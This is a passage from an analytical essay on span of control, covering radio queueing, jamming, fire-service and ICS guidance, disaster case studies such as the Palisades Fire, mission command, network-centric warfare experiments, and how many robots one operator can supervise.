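Under reporting by exception, subordinates call only when something departs from the plan. If this doubled the time between calls in the M/M/1 example, the delay with seven subordinates would fall from 600 seconds to 75. Halving the length of each exchange instead, at the original call rate, would reduce the delay to less than 40 seconds. But under reporting by exception, a commander can't tell whether a silent crew is doing well or is trapped with a broken radio. A commander who worries about this will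 ask for reports, as the one at the house fire did six times in a minute. Brief roll calls at fixed times would use some of the time saved but give the commander less reason to ask.

Aides can do much of the commander's listening, but they don't make the channel less crowded and, like a staff, they leave the decisions to him. Chase's design for a fire's communications trailer had places for four radio operators and a telephone operator, who could take down messages while the commander dealt with something else.

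Text saves the most air time. Parness judged that 84 percent of the calls from Los Angeles police cars were routine enough to send as data, which would need only a fifth to a fifteenth of the air time. Since these calls took up 72 percent of the cars' transmitting time, Parness estimated, without a trial, that the total would fall to between 33 and 42 percent of what it had been. People can also read a text when they are ready, and can read it when noise would drown out a voice. ECN's *Texting proves beneficial in auditory overload situations* (2013) reports on Canadian military research that tested adding text to speech for soldiers surrounded by radios, loudspeakers and weapon noise. But a commander who receives forty texts still has to read them, or have someone choose which ones he sees.

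A shared map of every unit's position can remove many routine questions and answers, but it does much less for calls that need a decision. If a unit meets an unexpected enemy, the map may show the commander where, but he still has to decide whether to send help and discuss it with the unit's leader. Even the radio network that the pentomic planners wanted would mainly have added capacity for messages.

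### Jamming

In Ukraine, both armies jam each other's communications by transmitting noise on the frequencies the enemy uses. This leaves less capacity for messages just when a battle gives units more to report. Units that transmit for long also risk revealing their position, so they may have to stay silent even on a frequency that still works.

Jamming can use up the commander's time as well. In the earlier example, each exchange took 16 seconds of talk and 24 seconds of checking and deciding. If everyone has to say everything twice, the talk takes 32 seconds and the exchange 56. Five subordinates then keep the commander busy 93 percent of the time, as seven did before, and a sixth overloads him. If everyone has to say everything four times, he can handle only three subordinates.

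More radio channels help only if the enemy cannot jam them too. Telephone wire and messengers avoid jamming, but wire takes time to lay and messengers are slow. The commander can also reduce the need to call by telling subordinates the purpose and limits of their task in advance and letting them choose the method. Armies call this mission command, and it requires subordinates who can judge for themselves when the plan no longer fits.

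An army that uses data links and shared maps to give a commander ten units instead of five risks overloading him if the enemy jams the links. The commander would still have to direct all ten, with no intermediate leaders to take over some of the work.

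## How danger and speed narrow the span, and what happens when it is exceeded

Jamming reduces the number of people a commander can direct by making each conversation take longer. Danger and speed have a similar effect even when the radios work. FEMA accepts that hazards and distance change the right span but gives no separate figures for them. The right span also depends on the subordinates' experience and the links between their tasks.

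### Why some subordinates take more time

When there is danger, a leader has to know where everyone is. If a roof is about to fall, he has to order every crew out and then check that each has left. At 20 seconds per crew, checking three crews takes one minute, and checking eight takes more than two and a half. A crew that missed the order stays under the roof until he reaches it. He also has to keep watching the building, which leaves him less time for the crews.

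Orders go out of date sooner when conditions change quickly. Suppose a leader at a fire needs two minutes to hear from a crew, decide what it should do and tell it. With five crews, he gets back to each one every ten minutes. If the fire changes enough to require new orders every five minutes, each crew spends at least half its time following instructions that no longer fit. With two crews, he gets back to each every four minutes and can keep up.

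Distance prevents commanders from checking on people the quickest way, by looking at them. NFCC's *Sectorisation*, guidance for British fire services, advises that a commander who can monitor the work by walking around probably doesn't need sectors, the parts of an incident that other officers supervise for him. But he cannot watch the front and rear of a building at once. The problem is worse in tall buildings, where the officers in charge of firefighting and of the search above the fire normally stand two floors below it, so they direct people they cannot see.

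Inexperienced subordinates ask more questions and may not recognize what they should report, so their leader has to check on them more often. London Fire Brigade's *Organisation at incidents* (2024) suggests a fuller briefing for crews with little experience of the type of incident.

Tasks that affect one another create work for the leader that no single crew's report would show. A crew that breaks a window lets in air, which may drive the fire toward another crew searching upstairs. The number of pairs of crews that could interfere with each other rises from three with three crews to ten with five and 28 with eight. Most of these pairs will never cause trouble, but the leader has to work out which ones might.

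In a fast house fire, crews can be in danger, out of sight and dependent on each other, while the situation changes every few minutes. A leader might struggle with three crews during the fire but manage eight during the mop-up.

### American, British and Australian figures

The London Fire Brigade defines span of control as the number of lines of "relatively constant communication" a commander has to maintain, and recommends no more than five. The limit may need to fall to two or three in a fast-moving or complex incident, and can rise above five if the incident is stable or people need to talk to the commander less often.

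These figures fit the simple queueing model, in which doubling the rate of calls halves the number of subordinates a commander can handle, from five to two or three. But the policy includes no measurements to support its figures, so the match may be a coincidence.

In Australia, the NSW Rural Fire Service's *Incident Ground Organisation* (March 2024) sets a higher limit of about eight units or groups of units under any one person's direct control.

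| Guidance | Usual figure | How it changes with conditions |
|---|---|---|
| ICS manual, 1981 | 3 to 7, with 5 as a rule of thumb | Depends on incident, task, hazards and distance |
| FEMA, current | 5, as a guideline | Depends on the same four things |
| London Fire Brigade | Up to 5 | 2 or 3 if fast or complex, more than 5 if stable |
| NFCC, for British services | None | Add sectors when demands on the commander are high |
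| NSW Rural Fire Service | Up to about 8 | No separate figures |

The gap between five and eight partly reflects different ways of counting. In London's example of a span of five, the commander directs only two working crews. The other three people who report to the commander have specific jobs, such as keeping track of firefighters in breathing apparatus. The Australian rule counts units, so the same commander might have a span of two or three under it. A rural service also fights many fires in open country, where crews may need less constant direction than they would inside a burning building.

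The College of Policing defines span of control much as London does, as the number of lines of communication one person can realistically maintain, and says the number varies. This is more useful than counting names on an organisation chart because it includes anyone who keeps contacting the commander. NFCC's *Organisation of the fire control function* describes a control room where one commander usually manages several incidents while several staff members try to get the commander's attention.

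Narrowing the span can add layers of command between a crew and the commander, which matters most when a fire is moving fast. Suppose a commander has twelve crews. With a limit of five, he can appoint three sector commanders with four crews each, and a crew's warning reaches him through one person. With a limit of three, he needs four sector commanders, one more than he can supervise directly, so he has to put two operations commanders above them, and the warning passes through two people. Both British documents advise commanders to keep the structure as simple as possible because extra layers can obstruct information. A narrow span therefore works best in a fast fire if sector commanders can act on a warning before passing it on.

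### The Palisades Fire

The fire that began in Pacific Palisades, Los Angeles, on January 7, 2025 overloaded several supervisors, but most of the problems had other causes. It burned 23,448 acres, destroyed 6,837 structures and killed 12 people. The Los Angeles Fire Department's internal review, *Palisades Fire After-Action Review Report* (2025), reconstructs the first day from radio traffic and nearly 100 interviews.

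The first commander was a battalion chief. Within about fifty minutes of the first emergency call, he had three groups defending houses, a supervisor on the edge of the fire, a staging area manager and a helicopter coordinator. That makes six direct reports, counted from the review's timeline, which is within the ICS range. He was also talking to the dispatch center and the county fire department, which was sending its own engines and aircraft.

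The fire grew faster than information about it could spread. Crews estimated it at 10 acres at 10:43 a.m. and 30 acres at 10:50. At 11:20 a command officer who had just arrived reported 30 acres to the dispatch center, and a minute later the incident commander reported 200.

An emergency medical captain took over the staging area at about 10:55. Three county engine crews asked for an assignment at 11:08 and got no reply. Four other engine crews formed a task force and waited about twenty minutes without an assignment. They then went to a 75-unit condominium complex in the fire's path, where they fought the fire and evacuated residents. At 11:20 the captain asked for more people to help run the staging area. A minute later another task force arrived, found the captain overwhelmed, and left to defend houses on its own initiative.

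Emery had argued that one staging manager could look after a hundred teams, because he only records where they are going. At this point about twenty city engines had reached the fire, along with some from the county. But the captain had to do more than keep records. The engines had to be formed into task forces, some were checking in on the wrong radio channel, and the staging area was on an evacuation route full of residents' cars. Within minutes the fire was reaching the staging area too.

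The operations chief started dividing the fire into branches and more divisions, the standard way to reduce his span. Later in the day, calls about trapped patients, hikers who needed rescue and burning backyards still reached him and began to overwhelm him. At the same time, members of the department's incident management team were arriving and trying to work out their roles. The organization changed again over the next few hours, which confused some of the crews.

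Other crews had no supervisor. Dispatchers sent engine companies to cover fire stations in the area, and many joined the firefighting. Some worked for hours without a leader, and commanders did not know where they were. When a firefighter's emergency came over the radio, the operations chief tried to identify the injured person and account for everyone, but could not do so conclusively. This was the most dangerous result of the weak supervision, because nobody could be sure whether someone else was missing.

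Giving the first commander four subordinates instead of six would have solved none of the many other problems. Dispatchers first sent seven fire companies, although the department's plan for a day of such high fire danger called for 27. The repair yard held 40 engines that could not be used. For several minutes, crews shared a radio channel with those fighting another fire, in Hollywood. Abandoned cars blocked the road to the threatened houses, the water supply began to fail, and violent winds grounded all aircraft at about 7:45 p.m.

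The clearest lesson about span is that commanders need enough supervisors. When the commander needed someone to run a division, he used the leader of an engine strike team, who then had to split the division and the strike team with a trainee. The review notes that the department has often taken leaders from their strike teams in this way, and recommends sending spare chief officers on high-hazard days so that each team can keep its own leader.

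The police had similar difficulty keeping track of people. ABC7's *LAPD's response during Palisades Fire was marked by miscommunication, confusion, report says* describes a police review that found no official log of about 700 officers and several management teams assigned to one operation. The fire department's account may change. LAFD's *Palisades After-Action Review Report Drafts and Final* (2025) states that a new fire chief ordered an independent review on taking office.

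### Lahaina and Baltimore

The August 2023 fire in Lahaina, Hawaii, exposed serious failures of command but is weaker evidence about span. The Christian Science Monitor's *New report on Maui fire details firefighters' bravery* (2024) gives the death toll as 101 and reports that the Maui Fire Department had committed nearly everyone it had to a series of fires that day. The department therefore had few people left who could have become supervisors.

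Agencies can keep every supervisor's span within limits and still lack a link between their commanders. Civil Beat's *Maui fire report details heroism and need for more equipment* (2024) reports that firefighters radioed the police for help with evacuations, but the two departments were not together at the command posts. The fire department's review said they should have been. Fallen poles and wires had already blocked roads, and commanders working side by side could have shared what they knew about the blockages and agreed on a route.

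The Fire Safety Research Institute's separate *Lahaina Fire Incident Analysis Report* (2024) also examined incident management. According to Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2024), the report recommended clearer roles for the staff of Maui's emergency management agency and a place for the electric company at the command post. It also found that only two of the five sirens along that part of the coast were operable, and that about 87 percent of people said they had received no text from the county about the high winds. None of these findings shows that a supervisor had too many subordinates.

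Faculty and staff at Johns Hopkins University reviewed the Baltimore police response to the unrest of April 2015. Domestic Preparedness quotes their recommendation that police deployments at mass demonstrations follow the ICS principles for the chain of command, "including span of control and unity of command". The review also found several weaknesses in how the city trained for ICS and used it. The review supports teaching police supervisors to watch their spans, but it doesn't establish how much of the trouble in 2015 came from spans that were too wide.

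These cases suggest that span is seldom the main cause of a disaster, though investigators can't test whether narrower spans would have changed the outcome.

### Trained crews and strangers

Some scholars think ICS is unsuitable for many disasters. In *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (2006), Buck, Trainor and Aguirre studied its use in nine disasters to which FEMA sent urban search and rescue teams. They found that it worked best when the people using it already formed a community, when the work was routine for them, and when there was little "emergence", meaning new groups and improvised arrangements, such as neighbors starting to dig through rubble. They concluded that the government's attempt to make ICS the basis of all disaster management would probably not succeed as intended.

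Each of these conditions also affects how many people a supervisor can direct. Firefighters who have trained together understand short orders and know what to report. A church group with three trucks of bottled water may need the supervisor to explain the radio, the map and why they cannot drive down a certain road. If forty volunteers arrive and report to nobody, the supervisor's official span stays at five, but somebody still has to find out what the volunteers are doing. Dividing them into groups of five would help only if there were eight leaders they would accept.

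A wildfire system also does not always suit other professionals. Australia's version of ICS treats span of control as one of three key principles. In *AIIMS doctrine*, Conway, a former senior officer of Victoria's Country Fire Authority, writes that the system has sometimes become a rigid set of rules. Victoria's State Emergency Service changed the structure for long floods, giving more weight to predicting which communities the water would reach. Police forces built a modified version for terrorism. Conway wants the doctrine to put as much emphasis on flexibility, matching the size of the organization to the incident, and unity of command as on its three key principles.

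*The Missing Piece of NIMS* (2012) makes a related criticism of American training, arguing that the national system has given responders checklists and terms without preparing commanders for the chaotic early stage of a disaster. The 1981 manual expected supervisors to have too many people at that same stage.

Defenders of ICS reply that agencies often use it badly or hardly use it. Riecker, in *Five Domains of Incident Management*, calls it a great tool but says that most implementations he sees are done improperly, and that ICS is written into many emergency plans but then nobody uses it. He blames poor teaching. Wilson (2013), in *Lessons learned the hard way*, reports that more than five million people had completed FEMA's introductory online course by April 2013, and that critics and supporters generally agree that implementation is a problem. An online course can teach someone that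 five is the usual span, but it gives no practice in handing over three crews during a building fire.

*Examining the utility of ICS*, a study by Good, an officer of California's state fire agency, surveyed 118 people in 2012. About 94 percent said their organizations had adopted the national system, but fewer than 70 percent said they complied with its requirements. Good warns that this was a small convenience sample, and nearly three quarters of it came from the fire service. He attributes the gap to training, resistance to change, and possibly incompatible cultures, which comes close to conceding the critics' point.

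Another defense is that the original system was better than the one agencies now learn. *The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* (2015) argues that successive revisions simplified the California design and let important functions decline, especially long-range planning and information handling. If so, some failures in long disasters may come from a lack of planners rather than from ICS itself. But the California designers had tested their version mainly at fires, so this does not show that it would have worked with volunteers and unfamiliar agencies.

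Both sides can cite Hurricane Katrina in 2005. In *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina*, Moynihan found that responders did not use ICS successfully, yet none of the later official reviews questioned the basic approach. In the full report, from the IBM Center for The Business of Government, he describes ICS as a hierarchy that manages a network. A crisis requires skills from many organizations but also quick decisions, so ICS puts a central command over agencies that remain separate.

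The results were better in Mississippi. *Unified Command and the State-Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina in Mississippi* reports that state and federal officials successfully shared command. They modified ICS so that the two governments made decisions jointly at every level instead of only at the top. This probably meant fewer disagreements had to go up the chain, though it also gave each official a counterpart to consult. The example shows that ICS can work in a catastrophe between agencies that do not normally work together, at least when they have clear authority and sit in the same place, but it is weaker evidence about unorganized volunteers.

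The claim that agencies implement ICS badly is hard to test, because defenders of ICS can blame almost any failure on bad implementation. The claim would be more convincing if agencies that had trained together did well in unfamiliar disasters and those that had not trained together did badly. Even then, Buck and his colleagues would be partly right, since the training would have created the community they thought ICS needed.

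### Mission command

Armies can also deal with speed by supervising subordinates less closely instead of giving each leader fewer of them. Looser supervision may let a commander direct more subordinates. Under mission command, the commander sets the purpose and limits of a task and lets subordinates choose the method. For example, a company ordered to keep the enemy off a bridge until noon can move from one bank to the other without asking permission.

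Suppose each unit needs two minutes of a commander's time every ten minutes, which limits him to five units. If he briefs everyone well beforehand, each may need him only every thirty minutes, and he can direct fifteen for as long as the plan holds. If something happens that requires different new orders for every unit, the last of the fifteen waits half an hour for them, compared with ten minutes for the last of five.

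Subordinates therefore have to act on their own when the plan fails, and their commander must be able to predict roughly what they will do. Shared training makes this possible. If every company commander has learned to protect an exposed flank, a neighboring commander can rely on that without being told.

Subordinates also need to understand the purpose well enough to choose between two reasonable actions. A captain told only to "hold the bridge" would not know what to do if the enemy crossed elsewhere. If he had been told to "hold the bridge so that the hospital can evacuate," he could infer that he should move to protect the hospital's road.

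Mission command requires commanders to tolerate honest mistakes. An officer who expects punishment for a wrong decision will ask permission first, which brings back the calls that mission command was supposed to remove. Danger limits how much error a commander can accept. A platoon that takes the wrong hill can often withdraw, but a crew that opens the wrong door in a burning building may kill the people behind it. This is one reason fire services are wary of crews who assign themselves work. London Fire Brigade warns that without a thorough briefing, crews may deploy themselves or act outside the commander's plan.

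Crews acting independently at the Palisades Fire had mixed results. The task force that went to the condominium complex chose a useful job without being assigned one. Another group of firefighters stayed to prepare houses that were not yet threatened because they expected the fire to run back up the hill. But some of the companies without leaders joined existing teams with no clear idea of the commander's intent and no communications plan. LAFD also found that some firefighters left less appealing tasks for more attractive ones, and that agencies under the same leader took incompatible approaches. These crews were free to act on their own, as in mission command, but had not received the briefing that is supposed to come first.

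Mission command also suits separate tasks better than connected ones. Two companies clearing different valleys can improvise freely. But if one must stop shooting just before the other charges, improvisation by either could kill people in the other, so someone has to control the timing. The pentomic planners faced this problem when they wanted scattered battle groups to come together for an attack.

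Heavy casualties undermine mission command by removing experienced captains. The proposal to revive the pentomic division has the same weakness. A commander with ten units could add a level of command, but that would take even more experienced officers away from the companies.

Armies have not always used mission command to widen their spans. The German army, which historians most often associate with mission command, had the spans of two in its corps and divisions that Foster criticized in 1911. A commander with few subordinates can use the time he saves to think ahead, visit the front or deal with an emergency, and he has some capacity left if they all need him at once.

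Mission command does not solve the problem that Buck and his colleagues identified either, because it depends on shared training and mutual understanding, which volunteers who met that morning lack. They may do excellent work on their own, but a commander cannot safely count them as subordinates who need little supervision.

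## The prediction that networks would flatten military hierarchies

Mission command saves a commander time because his subordinates have learned beforehand how to act without him. In the late 1990s a group of American defense writers developed a doctrine called network-centric warfare. They argued that computer networks could save him more time by showing every unit the same picture of a battle as it happened, and they expected armies to need fewer levels of command as a result.

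### How the argument works

The best-known statement of this prediction is in *Network Centric Warfare*, a 1999 book by Alberts, Garstka and Stein, published by a Pentagon research program. They gave the customary span of control as "5, plus or minus 2" and thought it came from the number of relationships one person can manage. They argued that small spans had given large organizations many levels, which greatly slowed the flow of information. New sensors and weapons, they believed, were about to give commanders many more things to direct, and the traditional response would be to add another level. They called this unacceptable and wanted to widen the span instead.

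They reasoned that a network would pass each unit's reports and sensor data to all the others, so the units would share an awareness of the battle. This would allow self-synchronization, in which units coordinate without waiting for orders. A commander with less coordinating to do could direct more units, and an army with wider spans would need fewer levels.

To self-synchronize, units need both a shared map and rules that specify what result to aim for in a given situation. Suppose a company's tanks report their fuel automatically, and the rule is that a supply unit sends a truck when fuel falls below one third. The truck can set out before anyone asks for it, and nobody at battalion headquarters has to find a truck and give an order. Alberts and colleagues saw the most promise in supporting work such as supply and artillery fire, and accepted that some relationships were not suited to self-synchronization.

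An example with invented figures shows how this could widen a span. Suppose a commander spends eight minutes an hour on each unit, and two minutes an hour on each pair of units to keep them out of each other's way. Five units take 40 minutes and their ten pairs take 20, which fills the hour. If the units coordinate entirely among themselves, he can direct seven. Ten would still be too many, because dealing with each of them would take 80 minutes in total. For him to direct more than seven, the network would also have to reduce the time he spends on each unit.

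*Power to the Edge* (Alberts and Hayes, 2003) argued that the middle of the hierarchy should shrink. Middle levels pass goals down, turn them into plans, watch the results and report back up. They have less to do if the people at the "edge" of the organization, who deal directly with the enemy, can get information for themselves and work with their peers.

Their main historical example is the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805, where Admiral Nelson commanded 27 ships of the line in two columns. He discussed his plan with his captains in a series of meetings. Once the fighting started, they had almost no way to communicate, but they supported each other and did not lose a ship. Trafalgar is a good example of a wide span, but it is better evidence for mission command than for data links, because the captains coordinated through skill, trust and a plan they all understood.

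### The first experiments

Alberts and colleagues relied heavily on Fleet Battle Experiment Delta, a naval exercise off Korea in October 1998. Real and simulated forces defended South Korea against hundreds of boats carrying North Korean special forces. Army helicopters, Navy patrol planes and other aircraft shared one picture of the battle and coordinated their attacks from the bottom up. A tenth as many boats got through, and the defenders needed half as much time.

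This is direct evidence for self-synchronization, and among services that usually find it hard to work together. Alberts and colleagues do not report that any commander directed more units than usual, so it is not evidence about span. An Army experiment with a digitized division also left span untested. The time to write a division plan fell from 72 hours to 12, but nobody gave the general more brigades to see whether he could handle them.

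In the largest trial, in the mid-1990s, the US Air Force flew more than 12,000 sorties in which groups of two to eight F-15 fighters fought mock battles against up to sixteen opponents, by day and by night. Some groups had only voice radio, while others also had Link 16, a data link that displays the aircraft detected by any member of the group or by the AWACS radar plane controlling it. According to RAND's later analysis, the F-15s with Link 16 shot down about two and a half times as many opponents for each aircraft they lost as those with only voice radio.

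Over voice radio, the AWACS controller could describe about three aircraft every ten seconds, and each pilot had to build a picture of the battle in his head. Link 16 has 128 time slots a second, each of which can carry the position of one aircraft. Pilots using Link 16 said they spent much less time working out where everyone was. Wingmen, who had mostly gathered information and guarded against surprise attacks, could now also attack.

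The performance result is strong because the communications were the main difference between the groups, but the explanation for it is weaker. RAND used a model of a single fight between four F-15s and four opponents to calculate how good each pilot's information was, and learned about awareness and decisions from a handful of pilots. It had no data on how the pilots interacted.

The trials did not test span of control either. An AWACS plane controlled both the groups that had the data link and those that did not. A flight leader whose wingman is free to attack has about twice the firepower, but he still leads one wingman.

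### The Stryker brigade

In May 2003 RAND studied one of the Army's new Stryker brigades, which have wheeled armored vehicles linked by a digital network, during an exercise at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana. Aviation Week's *SBCT exercise showed benefits of net-centric operation, RAND says* reports that the brigade had a significant information advantage over a light infantry brigade without digital equipment and fought more effectively. In attacks on a defended mock village, the Stryker brigade lost about one soldier for each enemy casualty, while light infantry had lost about ten.

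It is hard to say how much of this was due to the network, because light infantry attack on foot and the Stryker brigade had armored vehicles and more reconnaissance troops. The study also compared two organizations with nearly the same structure. Each brigade commander had three infantry battalions, with companies, platoons and squads below them.

The network worked less well in Iraq. Nextgov's *A rough ride for battlefield systems* (2005) describes a leaked Army report on the first Stryker brigade to deploy. The brigade's command systems were too slow, overheated, and did not work well with other systems. An army that had removed a level of command because of the exercise would have had to fight without that level while these faults persisted.

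### Groups without leaders

A few laboratory experiments have changed the organization as well as the communications. Alberts and Hayes describe one by Leavitt and Bahrami, in which small groups solved a puzzle that required a piece of information from each member. Some groups formed a hierarchy, and others formed a circle with no appointed leader. The hierarchy was faster, but the circle learned more quickly when the task changed and had better morale. Alberts and Hayes argue that a modern network can offer the advantages of both because it can connect everyone to everyone else. The experiment did not include a group connected in that way.

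Later researchers tested the idea with ELICIT, an online game developed for the Pentagon's command and control research program. Seventeen players receive fragments of information about a planned terrorist attack and have to work out who will attack what target, where, and when. In the hierarchical version, a coordinator directs four team leaders, who each direct three players. In the edge version, nobody is in charge, and all the players can read and post information anywhere. Edge groups did better than hierarchies in some conditions and on some measures.

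ELICIT comes closer than the military trials to testing whether an organization can do without levels, since the edge groups had none. But the players in the hierarchy could not read everything that other teams posted, so the two versions differed in access to information as well as in leadership. A hierarchy in which all players could read every post might have done as well as the edge groups. The game also removes the leader instead of giving him more subordinates, so it does not test a wide span of control. Its players only have to find an answer and do not have to allocate scarce resources, such as a single helicopter that three units need.

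| Evidence | What the researchers compared | What it supports | Did span vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Battle Experiment Delta | Networked and ordinary defense against boats | Self-synchronization, better performance | Not reported |
| F-15 trials | Data link and voice radio | Better information, better performance | No |
| Stryker exercise | Networked brigade and light infantry brigade | Better information, better performance | No |
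| ELICIT | Leaderless groups and hierarchies | Solving some problems without leaders | Only by removing the leaders |

There is therefore good evidence for the early steps of the argument, from shared information to better performance, and fair evidence for self-synchronization. The last two steps, wider spans and fewer levels, rest almost entirely on reasoning.

### Most of the levels survived

When the US Army began reorganizing around brigades in 2003 and 2004, its early plans merged the three levels above them (division, corps and army) into two, but it ended up keeping all three. Most of the new brigades had only two maneuver battalions, so their commanders had a narrower span of control than before, despite better communications. In 2013 the Army decided to give most of these brigades a third maneuver battalion.

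In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army also used new networks while keeping its existing levels of command. The *Network Centric Warfare Case Study*, on the operations of V Corps and the 3rd Infantry Division, credits the networks with faster decisions. But an order from the corps still went through a division, a brigade and a battalion before it reached a company.

China's army is the main exception. In 2017 it abolished most of its divisions and regiments. A group army, its equivalent of a corps, now directs brigades, which direct battalions. A typical group army has six combined-arms brigades and six supporting ones. Chinese military writers connected this flatter structure with information technology, but the army was also cutting troops and wanted brigades that could deploy on their own. The army has not fought a war with this structure, so nobody knows how well a general can direct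 twelve brigades in battle.

### Why the same links can centralize command

A general who makes decisions for a platoon needs to know what the platoon can see, and a platoon leader who makes them himself needs to know what the rest of the force is doing. When communication is difficult, both lack information, and an army has to let the platoon leader decide because the general cannot find out enough in time. A network that makes communication easier gives the platoon leader the wider picture, which makes it safer to leave decisions to him, but it also gives the general a view of the platoon, which makes it possible to take those decisions away.

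Alberts and Hayes recognized that a well-networked force could centralize command almost completely. They wrote that whether to do so would depend on factors such as trust between units and the competence of the people in them. They called micromanagement a failure by commanders to do their own job properly.

Commanders often have a reason to direct small units themselves. Alberts and colleagues noted that small events had begun to have large political effects, such as the deaths of 18 American soldiers in Mogadishu in 1993 and the accidental bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. They expected better information to prevent such disasters. But a general who can watch a platoon on a screen, and knows that its mistake could end his campaign, will be tempted to direct it himself.

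In Iraq and Afghanistan, some senior commanders used the networks to make tactical decisions themselves. The defense scholar P. W. Singer described a four-star general who watched drone video of a compound for two hours, then ordered the strike himself and chose the size of the bomb.

Directing small units in this way does not give a general a wide span in any useful sense. Suppose he has three brigades, each with four battalions of four companies. He can look at any of the 48 companies, but giving each one two minutes would take more than an hour and a half. While he directs one company, the other 47 and his three brigade commanders have to manage without him. The officers between him and that company also lose track of what it is doing unless someone tells them about his orders.

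### McChrystal's task force

The best-known success of the networked approach is the special operations task force that General Stanley McChrystal commanded in Iraq. It was fighting al-Qaeda in Iraq, whose small cells could move and regroup faster than his teams could get approval for a raid. Intelligence from one raid often sat unread while the people it concerned got away.

McChrystal shared information far more widely than was usual in special forces, and let lower-ranking officers act on it. He used to approve strikes personally, sometimes after an aide woke him in the night. He realized he rarely knew more about the target than the people asking, so he told them to decide for themselves. The task force carried out 18 raids in August 2004 and about 300 in August 2006.

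The technology carried the information, but the task force had to keep working at the shared understanding, which took a lot of people's time. A video conference brought together as many as 7,000 people for up to two hours almost every day. At most, that came to 14,000 working hours a day, or the full working day of 1,750 people. McChrystal also sent some of his best officers to embassies and intelligence agencies as liaisons, and had members of one team serve for months with another so that the teams would trust each other.

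The number of raids measures activity better than success, and other things changed over the same two years, including the supply of drones and analysts. Still, the case is good evidence that a large organization can share information widely and delegate decisions. It is weaker evidence for flattening, because McChrystal kept the chain of command and used it less for approvals. Most armies would also find it harder to give their units this much freedom, because his teams were unusually experienced and two teams raiding different houses need less coordination than two battalions attacking the same hill.

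### Ukraine and current American programs

Ukraine has gone further than most countries in giving troops shared battlefield software. Its Delta system puts reports from drones, satellites and soldiers on a common map, and in August 2025 the defense ministry said it had extended Delta to every level of the armed forces. Some other programs help gunners calculate their fire, and others pass targets to the nearest artillery. A drone team can now get a target to a gun crew without sending a request up one chain of command and down another, which is close to what Alberts and colleagues meant by self-synchronization.

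The army's structure did not become flatter. In 2025 Ukraine began grouping its brigades into permanent corps, replacing temporary headquarters that had passed brigades back and forth and often did not know them well. The software showed everyone where the brigades were, but someone still had to decide which brigades got reserves and look after each brigade from month to month. Ukrainian officers have complained about senior commanders who watch live drone video and give orders to small groups of soldiers.

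The US Army is building its own shared software under a program called Next Generation Command and Control, which the 4th Infantry Division began testing in 2025. The software is meant to put information about the enemy, artillery, supplies and friendly units in one place, so that commanders can decide faster and work from smaller command posts. Headquarters, which grew during the earlier period of networking, may shrink as a result, but the division has kept its brigades and battalions during the tests. As of late 2026, no army appears to have removed a level of command because of these systems.

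Besides the risk of jamming, armies have practical reasons to be cautious about removing intermediate headquarters. These headquarters can take over when a commander dies, and officers learn to command larger units by serving in them. This helps explain why armies have used better communications to speed up their existing hierarchies, but it does not show that wider spans would fail when the network works.

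### Were the organizations ever redesigned?

Supporters of network-centric warfare can reply that armies never tried what they proposed. The reply has some merit because they had said in advance that other changes were needed too. Alberts and colleagues warned in 1999 that a network without new ways of organizing and operating could cause confusion and even worsen performance. Alberts and Hayes repeated in 2003 that an army had to redesign its doctrine, command, training and equipment together.

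In 1972 the US Navy introduced the F-14 fighter, whose radar gave its crew a much better view of the battle than crews of earlier fighters had. For six years, controllers on ships and in other aircraft kept directing the F-14s in the old way. During an exercise in 1978, F-14 crews were tracking Australian bombers that were trying to reach the fleet when a controller sent them after targets that did not exist. The Navy then adopted "command by negation", under which crews attack as they see fit unless a commander stops them. This let the crews make full use of the same radar.

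Command by negation probably lets one controller handle more fighters, since he no longer has to guide each one to its target. But the Navy kept the commanders and their right to intervene, so the example is better evidence for changing who makes a decision than for removing a level of command.

The pentomic planners removed the battalions before they had adequate radios, while later armies bought the networks but kept most of the levels of command, so neither experience is a fair test of the theory. In a fair test, two commanders would have the same network but different numbers of battalions, and would run the same exercise with the network working and with the enemy jamming it. Alberts and Hayes acknowledged in 2003 that a rigorous comparison would have to wait for more experiments. However, the F-15 and Stryker studies that RAND published afterward compared equipment, and the ELICIT experiments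 were run without the leader whose span of control Alberts and Hayes wanted to widen.

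## How many machines one person can supervise

The experiments on networked forces never gave a commander more units to direct. Robotics researchers have varied the number more readily, since simulated robots are easier to provide than real brigades. They use the term "fan-out" for the maximum number of robots one operator can run at once without loss of performance.

### Deriving fan-out

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time (NT), the time an operator can ignore the robot before its performance drops too low. Interaction time (IT) is the time the operator then needs to bring its performance back up to standard.

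Suppose a robot runs for four minutes unattended and then needs one minute of attention. After dealing with it, the operator has four minutes free, enough to give four other robots a minute each, and gets back to the first robot just as its time runs out. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, put this in general terms. The number of additional robots is the number of interactions that fit into one neglect time, so

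fan-out = NT / IT + 1

which here gives 4 / 1 + 1 = 5.

The result depends on how well the robots have to perform, because a stricter standard shortens the neglect time. It also depends on how the operator controls them. Crandall and colleagues had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes, using a joystick, instructions for the next junction, or a list of points to visit. After 30 seconds without attention, a robot with a list of points was still working at about 40 percent of its capacity, while robots controlled by the other two methods were making little or no progress.

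Estimates of fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise, vary from task to task. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood studied people who assigned goals to simulated search robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the gains from adding robots in that study levelled off at about eight, and that Olsen and Wood expected a different number for a different task. *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 1.66 in a search-and-rescue task, or 2.30 when the robot could make its own plans.

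The formula assumes that the robots are alike and independent, so that none can do another's job or affect another's performance. Crandall and colleagues tested its predictions with 24 people who each managed three robots looking for goals in a maze. The predictions were close in simple mazes, but people using the more demanding controls in complex mazes finished faster than predicted. Any robot could collect any goal, so they spread the robots out, waited for a goal to appear near one of them, and ignored the other robots.

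### Waiting and losing track

An operator with five of these robots has no spare time at all. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Keeping below that would leave room for only three robots. Robots also do not need attention neatly in turn, so some have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell added the waiting time (WT) to the formula:

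fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. After switching to a robot, the operator also needs a little time to work out what it is doing, which lengthens the interaction itself. The table adds these delays to the example one at a time, using invented figures, and each row includes the delays from the rows above.

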